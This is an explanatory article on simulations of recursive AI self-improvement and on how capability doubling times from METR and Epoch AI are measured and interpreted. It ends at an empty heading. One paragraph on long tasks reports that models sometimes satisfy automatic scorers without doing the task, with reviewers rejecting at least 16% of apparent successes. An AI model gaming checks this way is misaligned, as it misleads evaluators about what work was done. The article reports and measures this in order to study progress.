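# Simulations of recursive AI self-improvement and the interpretation of capability doubling times

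## Doubling times and the feedback loop in AI research

Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems help with the research that produces better AI systems. Economists, forecasters and AI researchers use equations and computer simulations to study whether it would make AI progress accelerate, and how soon. They often state the pace of progress as a doubling time, the time it takes for a quantity such as computing power or the length of task an AI system can complete to double.

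The process has already partly begun, though people still direct the work. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports that the share of its approved code written by AI rose from low single digits in percentage terms in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite this figure as a sign of rapid automation. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) reviewed the field for RAND, a policy research institute, in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*. They found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors, and no systematic reporting that would let outsiders work out how much faster research has become.

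### The arithmetic of doubling

A quantity grows exponentially when its rate of increase stays proportional to its size. Write $A$ for the quantity and $k$ for its growth rate. Then $dA/dt = kA$, and the solution is $A(t) = A_0 e^{kt}$, where $A_0$ is the starting value. The quantity has doubled when $e^{kt} = 2$, which gives

$$\text{doubling time} = \frac{\ln 2}{k} \approx \frac{0.693}{k}$$

For an example, take a figure from Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Better algorithms cut the training time that a language model needs to match GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, at predicting text. Between 2019 and 2026 that time fell by a factor of 700. Spread evenly over seven years, this is a growth rate in efficiency of $\ln 700 / 7 \approx 0.94$ per year, and so a doubling time of about 0.74 years, or nearly nine months. (It is easy to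 slip here by putting a yearly percentage into the formula. A quantity that triples every year grows by 200% a year, but its $k$ is $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$ and not 2, so it doubles every 7.6 months and not every 4.2.)

The nine-month doubling time is an average calculated from two endpoints. The 700-fold increase between them could have come from steady doublings, from doublings that came faster and faster, or from one large jump in the middle. Only exponential growth has a constant doubling time. A quantity that gains ten units every year goes from 10 to 20 in one year, then needs two years to reach 40 and four more to reach 80. If the percentage growth rate rises, each doubling takes less time than the last. "Doubles every nine months" therefore summarizes a past period, and projecting it into the future assumes that the growth rate will stay the same.

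The choice of quantity matters just as much. If $A$ doubles every twelve months, then $A^2$ doubles every six, and the logarithm of $A$ grows linearly, so it has no constant doubling time. Two researchers could therefore agree about the underlying progress but measure different quantities and report doubling times that differ by a factor of two. This rarely causes trouble with computing power, because everyone counts the same operations, but AI capability has no agreed unit. Some researchers use the time horizon, which is the length of task a system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Others use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score on a scale where "twice as high" has no natural meaning.

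A speed-up is the factor by which AI assistance multiplies the pace of progress at a given moment. If a quantity grows exponentially, a speed-up of two halves its doubling time for as long as the speed-up lasts.

### What goes into a better model

Training compute is the computing power that a developer uses for the run that produces a model. Experiment compute is used to test research ideas, and it can be much larger than training compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other runs that never fed directly into a public product, and 10% to final training runs. Developers also need inference compute, the computing power that runs a model after training, whether the model is answering a chatbot user or doing research. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much inference compute companies devote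 to research, although this amount limits how much research AI systems can do.

Human researchers are another input. Total staff at the leading companies grew by a factor of roughly two to three a year between 2023 and 2025, though that count includes many people who do no research. Data is also an input, and it includes text from the internet, demonstrations by experts and, increasingly, records of a model's own attempts at problems with checkable answers. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet data is on track to grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress after 2028. Self-generated data has eased the shortage in mathematics and coding, where a computer can verify an answer quickly. Nobody yet knows how well the method will work in fields such as biology, where checking an answer may require a slow and expensive experiment.

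Algorithmic efficiency differs somewhat from these because it is a product of research. It is the inverse of the training compute required for a given level of capability, so if a new method reaches the same result with half the compute, efficiency has doubled. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A developer who doubles both has four times the effective compute.

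Effective compute is the product of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, so its growth rate is the sum of theirs. If each triples every year, doubling every 7.6 months, effective compute grows ninefold a year and doubles every 3.8 months. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses this addition to interpret reports of faster progress. If effective compute starts growing twice as fast while training compute keeps its old pace, the whole increase must come from efficiency. If the two had contributed equally, efficiency must grow three times as fast, because total growth rises from two parts to four while training compute still contributes one. If efficiency had supplied two thirds of the growth, it must grow 2.5 times as fast. Cotra's own range for this factor is about 2.5 to 3.

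The term "effective compute" has a second meaning in this literature. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses it for the amount of AI research labour that a fixed stock of chips can supply by running models, measured in human researchers. This quantity need not double at the same rate as the usual one, which concerns training models.

### Elasticity

To say how strongly one of these inputs affects an output, economists use elasticity: the percentage change in the output that follows from a 1% change in one input while the other inputs stay fixed. For example:

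If 1% more research labour makes algorithms improve 0.5% faster, the elasticity is 0.5. If the elasticity stays at 0.5, doubling the pace of improvement takes four times the labour, because $4^{0.5} = 2$.

When the elasticity is below one, a modest gain in output therefore requires a larger increase in input. Cotra uses this to estimate how much AI must be helping researchers if overall progress has doubled in speed. To allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share in it, she assumes that algorithmic efficiency is growing two to three times as fast as before. She also assumes that research labour and experiment compute matter about equally, which makes the elasticity for labour one half. Under these assumptions, the labour input must have grown by the square of the gain, to between four and nine times its earlier level.

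That answer depends heavily on the elasticity of 0.5. With an elasticity of 0.7, the same reasoning would give a range of about 2.7 to 4.8. Few people outside the companies have the data to tell which value is more accurate, and the elasticity could change as experiments become the scarcer input.

### The loop, and Good's argument

The feedback loop starts when a developer uses its current model to write research code and run experiments, which increases the company's total research effort. The developer then finds better algorithms sooner. These raise algorithmic efficiency, so the next training run produces a more capable model from the same chips. The developer uses that model for a larger share of the tasks, and the cycle repeats.

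Cunningham and colleagues draw the loop as a graph, with one arrow from algorithmic efficiency to AI capability and another from capability back to the rate of algorithmic improvement. Each arrow has an elasticity, and the strength of the loop is the product of the two. For example, if 1% more efficiency raises capability by 0.6%, and 1% more capability speeds up algorithmic improvement by 0.5%, then 1% more efficiency speeds up algorithmic improvement by 0.3%. Halving either elasticity halves this effect, and if either is zero there is no feedback. Whether progress accelerates depends on how the strength of the loop compares with the growing difficulty of finding the next improvement.

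Similar feedback loops already exist, such as better computer chips running better chip-design software, but they aren't considered explosions. Chan and colleagues argue that AI research may be different because AI could take over more of the work. As it replaces people on more of the research, each advance would speed up a larger part of the process that produces the next one. The loop could also be fast because developers can deploy an improved model almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually requires years for factories to be built. For this reason, many studies hold the supply of chips constant and examine what software improvements could do alone.

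The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic statement of the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), which most later authors date to 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design better machines, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

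*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that Good tacitly assumed the step can repeat, with each machine building the next. Even if it can, his conclusion also requires that a better designer always makes faster progress, which he did not prove. For example, a series of machines could have capabilities of 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, with each gain half the one before. Every machine would design a better one, as Good required, but none would ever reach 2.

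Gains might shrink like this because further improvements get harder to find as the designer improves. Research on computer chips, farming and new medicines, for example, has needed far more people over the years just to keep improvements coming at the old pace. Chan and colleagues list other frictions. Experiments need computing power and training needs data, and a cleverer machine does not automatically have more of either. Some research tasks may be hard to automate and delay the rest. Large training runs can take three months or more, regardless of who designed them. These obstacles do not refute Good's argument, but they mean that whether an explosion happens depends on the size of these effects, which researchers have to measure.

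### Extending a trend, solving a model, simulating

The simplest forecasting method is to measure how fast a quantity has grown and extend the trend. This predicts where the quantity will be on a given date if its growth rate holds. The forecaster doesn't need to know why it grew, which is useful when the causes are disputed. But the past trend combines the effects of any help from AI with those of growth in chips and staff, so extending it can't show what would happen if AI helped more or chips ran short.

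Solving a model means writing the feedback loop as equations and working out how they behave. The result is a condition, such as that progress accelerates if some quantity exceeds a threshold. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), for instance, the change occurs when the research system crosses a stability boundary rather than at a particular level of intelligence. Researchers can't derive a date from such a condition without numerical values, but they can use it to identify which quantities to measure.

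Those numbers are uncertain, and a Monte Carlo simulation shows how that uncertainty affects the result. The researcher gives each input a probability distribution instead of a single value, then repeatedly draws a random value for each input and solves the model. If the equations and distributions are right, the share of draws with a given outcome approximates the probability of that outcome.

Tadepalli both solves and simulates a model of a software intelligence explosion, meaning acceleration that sustains itself with computing power and human labour held constant. Solving the model gives two rates of return that must both exceed one for an explosion to occur. The first covers how fast AI research labour becomes cheaper to run, and the second how fast AI takes over tasks that only people could do. Tadepalli's best estimates are 1.07 and 3.45, so the point estimates alone imply an explosion.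 In the simulation, an explosion occurs in 49% of draws, because the first estimate is barely above one and its 95% interval runs from 0.45 to 2.52.

A simulation can also rank the sources of uncertainty. In Tadepalli's simulation, learning the true rate of efficiency progress would resolve 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while learning all the other inputs together would resolve only 24%. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Running more draws cannot reveal the effect of something the equations omit. Tadepalli's model includes only inference compute, and the paper states that it does not cover shortages of experiment or training compute, so the 49% figure does not account for them.

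The forecasters at the AI Futures Project met this limit in practice. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues recall that less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive simulated forecast had given less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, then published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The forecasters took its findings to imply a factor of about 1.7 at that company. This figure is uncertain because, as METR disclosed, Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

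Lifland and colleagues responded by using several methods to estimate when a company will have AI researchers so good that it would rather keep them than the best human team. Extending the trend in AI systems' research judgement gave July or September 2027, depending on how they treated uncertainty in the inputs. Extending the trend in staff's own estimates of their productivity gave mid-2028. When they kept only the simulation runs that matched the 1.7, the median date was February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates moved later again. Discarding the other runs does not fix the equations, though, which had made the observed speed-up look improbable. The group also looked for faults in the model but reached no strong conclusion about what had gone wrong.

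## What measured doubling times measure

The measured growth rate that forecasters most often quote when extending a trend comes from METR's work on time horizons. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) estimated that the length of software task the best models can complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR has since published a doubling time of 89 days. The two figures cover different years and partly different tasks, so they don't contradict each other. A reader who sees only one of them could easily mistake it for the speed of AI progress in general.

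### From timed tasks to a trend

METR first hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and timed them on tasks that a computer can score. Picking out the shell script from four file names takes a person three seconds. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another, given only examples, takes nearly an hour. The longest tasks, such as writing custom graphics-processor code to speed up a trading simulation, take eight hours or more.

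The original suite combined 170 tasks from three collections. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that no single benchmark was both easy enough to measure GPT-2 and hard enough to challenge Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. METR puts all the tasks on one scale by how long they take humans to complete. For most tasks it uses the geometric mean of the times from successful human attempts, and for the rest it uses estimates.

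METR then has an AI agent, meaning a model with software that lets it use tools, attempt each task several times. Longer tasks generally have lower success rates, and METR fits a logistic curve to the decline:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\ln h - \ln t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success, $t$ is the human time for the task, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$ the bracket is zero and $p$ is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. For the 80% horizon, $p = 0.8$ requires $\beta(\ln h - \ln t) = \ln 4$, which gives

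$$t_{80} = \frac{h}{4^{1/\beta}}$$

Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. A ratio of five corresponds to a $\beta$ of about 0.86.

The last step is to plot the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line. If the line rises by $b$ doublings a year, the doubling time is $1/b$ years. Kwa and colleagues obtained 207 days, with a 95% interval from 166 to 240. The curves used to estimate the horizons do not build in this growth, because release dates play no part in the estimates, as Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. But a straight line has only one slope, so it gives a single doubling time even if the points follow a curve.

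The slope of the trend is more trustworthy than any single model's horizon. If the suite contains tasks that are easy for AI relative to their length, every model's horizon comes out too long, which raises the trend line without changing its slope. The choice of people used to time the tasks can have the same kind of effect. Contractors whom METR gave issues from its own code took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. Timing every task on experienced maintainers might therefore divide all the horizons by ten without changing the doubling time.

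That reasoning fails if the error differs between short and long tasks, as Kwa and colleagues found when they repeated the analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues with human times estimated by annotators. Horizons on this benchmark doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. The annotators had underestimated the times for the easiest issues most, which shortens the horizons of weaker, mostly earlier models and makes the trend line steeper. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people. This would affect the doubling time mainly if that group was unusually slow or fast on tasks of a particular length.

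### Choosing the years and the tasks

In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks (METR, 2026). METR fitted the trend from three starting years and reported results on the old suite for comparison.

| Models released since | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 | Growth per year on the new figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
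| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

(The 2019 figure for the new suite reuses old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which METR did not test again.)

Moving the starting year by five years more than halves the doubling time, and statistics alone can't settle which starting year to use. A long window averages over years in which developers changed how they train models, while a short one reflects recent practice but contains few models. METR gives a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days for the fit since 2023 and none for the fit since 2024. Kwa and colleagues had earlier expressed low confidence in a trend for 2024 and 2025 alone because it rested on seven models.

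Quoted doubling times often omit the period over which they were measured. For instance, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the doubling time in METR's original plot as four months, but the paper that introduced the plot gave seven. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January release, uses 3.5 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year, and predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027.

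Changing the tasks also changes the measured doubling time, even when the models and dates stay fixed. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, 29 months apart. On the old suite their horizons were 5.4 and 138 minutes, which is 4.7 doublings, or one every 6.2 months. On the new suite they were 3.5 and 214 minutes, which is 5.9 doublings, or one every 4.9 months. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. It considers the new suite better but acknowledges that the quantity it estimates has changed slightly.

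A correction in March 2026 had a smaller effect. METR's page of current estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, reports a mistake in regularization, a penalty that discourages extreme values in curve-fitting. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR first estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at about 14.5 hours, and its data file now lists about 12.0. That is a reduction of 17%, or about a quarter of a doubling. The 89-day figure dates from January, before the correction, and lowering the newest horizons would lengthen it somewhat.

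### Running out of long tasks

To locate the 50% point, METR needs both tasks that a model passes and tasks that it fails. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the suite as "nearly saturated". When a model passes most of the longest tasks, its 50% point lies near or beyond the end of the data, so the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the curve.

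*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, a range of 3.7 doublings for one model. David Rein, a METR researcher, called the measurement "extremely noisy". When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it noted that its current tasks give unreliable measurements above 16 hours. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of coding agents, follows METR's rule and leaves models with measurements above 16 hours out of its trend lines. This keeps unreliable measurements out of the fit, but it also removes the strongest models, so the slope could not show a change of pace among them.

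Cheating adds to the difficulty. Models sometimes satisfy the automatic scorer without doing the task, so METR has people review suspicious runs. According to Metavert's summary of a May 2026 METR report, reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate. Suppose a model appears to pass half of these tasks, and 16% of its passes involve cheating. Its success rate is 50% if cheating counts as success, 42% if it counts as failure, and 46% if METR discards those runs. With the $\beta$ of 0.86 found above, counting cheating as failure instead of success makes the same model's horizon almost a third shorter.

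In November 2026, METR responded to the shortage of hard tasks by publishing new evaluations of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). These include more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer. Newsroom America, relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially but that models do worse on work requiring judgement. When models designed new AI evaluations, for example, METR's staff found none of the evaluations clearly useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Longer tasks extend the range of the old measure, but it still doesn't measure judgement, which is harder to score automatically.

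### What doubles when the horizon doubles

The two hours in a two-hour horizon refer to how long a task takes people, not how long the agent works. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length, and the odds on a particular task may be much better or worse. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its horizon at the time, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

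Reliability improves more slowly than the horizon does. In the logistic model, doubling the horizon $h$ adds $\beta \ln 2$ to the log-odds of success on any task. With $\beta = 0.86$, this raises a 50% success rate to 64% and an 80% success rate to 88%, which still leaves about one failure in eight. Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a graph requiring only 50% success gives no information about reliable performance. He is right that it can't show whether a system could be left unsupervised, though the 80% horizons do provide some information.

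METR responds to such complaints that the 50% and 80% trends are very similar, so it expects higher success rates to follow a similar trend. In the 2025 paper, the doubling times were 207 days at 50% and 204 days at 80%. More recent models fit this pattern less well. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes on the old suite, a ratio of nearly eleven. For the best public models in early 2026, METR estimated horizons of about 12 hours and 1.5 hours, a ratio of eight. Commenters on *METR Time Horizons* noticed that the 80% horizon returned to roughly its earlier slope after o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, while the 50% horizon did not slow as clearly.

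*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) raises the possibility that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, which would give its success rate a half-life. An agent with a 50% horizon of one hour would then have an 80% horizon of about 19 minutes, because $0.5^{19/60} \approx 0.8$. The ratio between the two horizons would be about three, which is smaller than METR has measured. In practice, success rates fall more gradually as tasks get longer, and agents also fail some tasks that people finish quickly.

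Whether the gap has really widened depends partly on how one draws the curves. METR's main method fits a separate steepness for each model. Nguyen and Fithian compared this with a version in which every model has the same $\beta$, and the shared version predicted held-out results better on all but one of twelve measures. But if $\beta$ is the same for everyone, so is the ratio $4^{1/\beta}$, and the 50% and 80% horizons must double at the same pace. The version that predicts better therefore cannot detect a widening gap at all. (Going up to 99% would not help much with the present tasks. If errors in the tasks made 2% of them impossible, no model could ever reach 99%.)

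Equal multiples of the horizon also don't represent equal gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian fitted a flexible curve to 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, instead of assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, then climbed at a fairly steady rate. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 therefore took a much smaller gain in ability than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models crossed that flat stretch between GPT-4, at 3.5 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 60 minutes, so some of the doublings counted since 2023 probably required little gain in ability.

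METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, unlike most paid work. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, such as a changing environment or a limited resource. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but their performance improved at a similar rate on the messier and cleaner halves of the set. This is evidence that the trend carries over to real work, but it is modest because even the messier tasks were scored automatically. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other areas, including self-driving and operating a computer. It found similar exponential trends but very different absolute horizons, using data that were often less robust.

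Figures from inside AI companies are closer to real work. OpenAI reported that its agents' success on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Drawing METR's logistic curve through each month's two success rates gives rough time horizons. The 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes to a little over two hours, doubling about every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16, and at that pace it would take a year and a half to double. The 80% values depend heavily on the shape of the curve because they lie far below the two-to-four-hour range, but they show how much a doubling time can depend on the success rate chosen to define the horizon.

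Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates similar 80% horizons for company work, at about nine minutes for Google and, after adjusting for faulty tasks and tools, 16 minutes for OpenAI. He calculates that benchmark-based estimates are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. Part of that gap comes from whose work is timed, since people who know a project can be up to ten times faster than METR's contractors. Correcting for a full tenfold difference would still leave the benchmark-based estimates three or four times longer. Those estimates are also uncertain because Naam derives them from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, not from direct measurements.

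### An index without a natural unit

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, calculates the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) with item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the form for a similar index of mathematical ability. The chance that model $i$ answers question $j$ correctly is

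$$\sigma\big(a_j(\theta_i - b_j)\big)$$

where $\theta_i$ is the model's ability, $b_j$ the question's difficulty, and $a_j$ how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones.

Adding 100 to every ability and every difficulty changes no prediction. Neither does doubling all the abilities and difficulties while halving every $a_j$. The data therefore don't determine the zero of the scale or the size of a point, so Epoch has to choose both. On the mathematics index, it set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 to match the ECI, which makes GPT-5's score 15% higher. If Epoch had chosen 30 and 50, GPT-5's score would be 67% higher, even though both models' answers would be the same.

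To get a doubling time from such an index, one has to decide what should double. Suppose the best score rises by 15 points a year, which is about the recent pace:

- If capability means $e^{\text{ECI}}$, its growth rate is 15 per year and it doubles every $\ln 2/15$ years, or 17 days.
- If capability means $2^{\text{ECI}/10}$, it doubles with every ten points, which takes eight months.

The models, tests and scores are identical in both cases, so no experiment could show which figure was right.

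The formula above gives the odds of success on question $j$ as $e^{a_j(\theta_i - b_j)}$. When ability rises steadily, these odds grow exponentially at a rate that depends on $a_j$. They double in half the time on a question that separates models twice as sharply. The odds therefore have a different doubling time for each kind of question and do not provide a natural unit.

Tying the index to something outside it is more useful. Naam describes a rule of thumb that about five ECI points have corresponded to one doubling of the 80% horizon among the models METR has measured. At 15 points a year, the horizon would double every four months. This figure is at least based on how long tasks take people, which can be checked. But it also has every limitation of the horizon, and the rule could stop working for models stronger than those in the sample.

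Changing the index's zero or unit does not affect comparisons of its pace. If the index rises twice as fast as before, that ratio stays the same after Epoch renumbers the scale, and each of the exponential versions above doubles in half the time. For example, Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's estimate that Anthropic's own variant of the ECI has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. An earlier estimate without the newest unreleased models was about 1.7. The ratio still depends on the periods compared, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's caution that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

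### Testing for acceleration

A shorter doubling time in a recent window suggests acceleration but doesn't establish it, because a few strong releases near the end of a short series can make the fitted trend steeper. In 2025, METR compared a straight line, an exponential and a hyperbola (a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date) for models released up to March of that year, and the exponential fitted the horizons best. Epoch tested a wider set of curves in April 2026.

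Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve, from one straight line to a hyperbola, to each of four measures: the ECI, its mathematics index, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, and an index from WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. For the logarithm of the horizon, a straight line means a constant doubling time and an upward bend means a shrinking one. Epoch fitted each curve to the early data, measured how well it predicted the next six months, then added another observation and repeated the process. Testing on later data guards against choosing a flexible curve only because it can bend through the points used to fit it. Epoch also removed observations to see whether the ranking of the curves changed, and interpolated between releases so that more frequent launches would not look like faster progress.

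There was strong evidence of acceleration on the ECI, the horizon and the mathematics index, relative to a single line since 2023. Two lines described the data best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which appeared in late 2024 and work through a problem at length before answering. The reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as ordinary models. Several curves that bend upward more smoothly predicted almost as well, so Epoch declined to give a precise growth rate. The split also coincided with more computing power per answer and heavier use of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. The test can't separate these causes from one another or from any help AI gave researchers.

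A one-time jump in the horizon can shorten the doubling time fitted to a window, even if the underlying pace of improvement never changes. A horizon that doubles every six months for three years and also gains an extra factor of four halfway through makes eight doublings in 36 months, so its endpoints give a doubling time of 4.5 months. METR's fit since 2023 spans the arrival of reasoning models, so its doubling time of 131 days combines a jump with two different growth rates, and no single model family may ever have improved at that rate.

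WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted it best. One explanation Epoch offers is that the benchmark allows five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not targeted in recent training. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which makes a break hard to detect. *WeirdML Time Horizons* converts results on this benchmark into time horizons and also finds that one curve fits well, from June 2023 to February 2026. But language models estimated how long the tasks take humans, and no people were timed to check those estimates. The three measures that did accelerate are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check an answer and developers can easily train on the result.

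## Returns to research: when each doubling comes faster than the last

Epoch's tests could show that progress had accelerated since 2023, but not whether it would keep accelerating. To predict that, forecasters need a model of how research turns into better algorithms. Most use one that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for productivity growth across a whole economy. In this model, once AI systems did all the research and the supply of chips stayed fixed, progress would keep accelerating only if the returns to research, $r$, were greater than one. Most estimates of $r$ for software related to AI are above one, but most of their uncertainty ranges extend below it.

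### The Jones model

Let $A$ be algorithmic efficiency and $L$ the amount of research labour at a given moment. Then

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta\, L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

where $\theta$ is a constant that depends on the units. Dividing both sides by $A$ gives the growth rate, $g = \theta L^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$.

The exponent $\lambda$ is the elasticity of progress with respect to labour, which Cotra took to be one half. Economists usually expect it to be below one, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work and some tasks have to wait for others to finish.

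The exponent $\beta$ describes how much harder improvements become to find as the easy ones run out. If $\beta = 1$ and the staff stays the same size, every doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate, so the next doubling takes twice as long. If $\beta = 0.5$, it takes 1.41 times as long. A fixed staff would produce steady exponential growth only if $\beta$ were zero.

AI developers have not had a fixed staff, of course. For efficiency to grow at a constant rate while labour also grows, $L^{\lambda}$ has to rise as fast as $A^{\beta}$. In terms of the growth rates $g_A$ and $g_L$, this means $\lambda g_L = \beta g_A$, or

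$$g_A = r\, g_L, \qquad r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}$$

With $r = 1.2$ and a workforce that doubles every year, efficiency doubles every ten months. If the workforce stopped growing, these doublings would take longer and longer, although neither exponent had changed. A constant doubling time in the historical record may therefore depend on exponential growth in the number of people doing the work. (When labour grows exponentially, cumulative effort grows at the same rate, so $r$ is also the number of doublings of efficiency from each doubling of cumulative effort.)

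### When AI does the research

Now suppose that AI systems take over all the research. Write $C$ for the computing power available to run them, and assume that the research each unit of computing power yields rises in proportion to algorithmic efficiency. Then $L = CA$, and the equation becomes

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta\, C^{\lambda} A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

With $C$ fixed, a doubling of $A$ doubles the AI workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by $2^{\lambda}$. Meanwhile, the greater difficulty of finding further improvements divides it by $2^{\beta}$. The outcome depends on which effect is larger:

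- If $\lambda > \beta$, so that $r > 1$, the growth rate rises with every doubling and the acceleration sustains itself.
- If $\lambda = \beta$, so that $r = 1$, the effects cancel and efficiency grows exponentially.
- If $\lambda < \beta$, so that $r < 1$, every doubling takes longer than the last.

*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) illustrates the threshold with a single AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency, after which the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two researchers need a month and a half. If every later doubling also takes 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, all the doublings, including the first, fit within eight months. But if the second doubling takes six papers and the third takes 18, they last three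 months and four and a half months. The number of researchers doubles each time, so progress accelerates only if each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the one before.

The assumption that $L = CA$ needs justification, because $A$ measures the computing power needed to train a model, while the size of the AI workforce depends on the computing power needed to run one. If better software lets a model run on less computing power, the same chips can run proportionally more copies. If it lets a model be trained with less computing power, the developer can train a more capable model, whose work may be worth that of several weaker ones. Chan and colleagues assume that the value of that work also rises in proportion to efficiency, and acknowledge that this is questionable.

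The compute needed to train a model can also fall faster than the compute needed to run it. When a new method allows a language model to be ten times smaller, the developer also needs only about a tenth of the training data, so running the model takes a tenth of the compute and training it takes about a hundredth. If every improvement were of this kind and developers used the savings to run more copies, the AI workforce would grow only with the square root of $A$, and acceleration would require $r > 2$. Eth and Davidson explain this relation but expect both kinds of efficiency to grow at similar rates, because some other techniques reduce only the compute needed to run a model. In image recognition, OpenAI found that running efficiency doubled every 15 months and training efficiency every 16 months, though over slightly different years.

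Cunningham and colleagues give a more general condition, in which the product of three quantities has to exceed one: $r$, the elasticity of research effort with respect to AI capability, and the elasticity of capability with respect to algorithmic efficiency. The rule that $r$ must exceed one assumes that both elasticities equal one. If 1% more capability adds only 0.5% to research effort, perhaps because people still do much of the work, $r$ has to exceed two, with the other elasticity still at one. So an $r$ above one doesn't imply that progress is already accelerating by itself.

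### How quickly the doublings shorten

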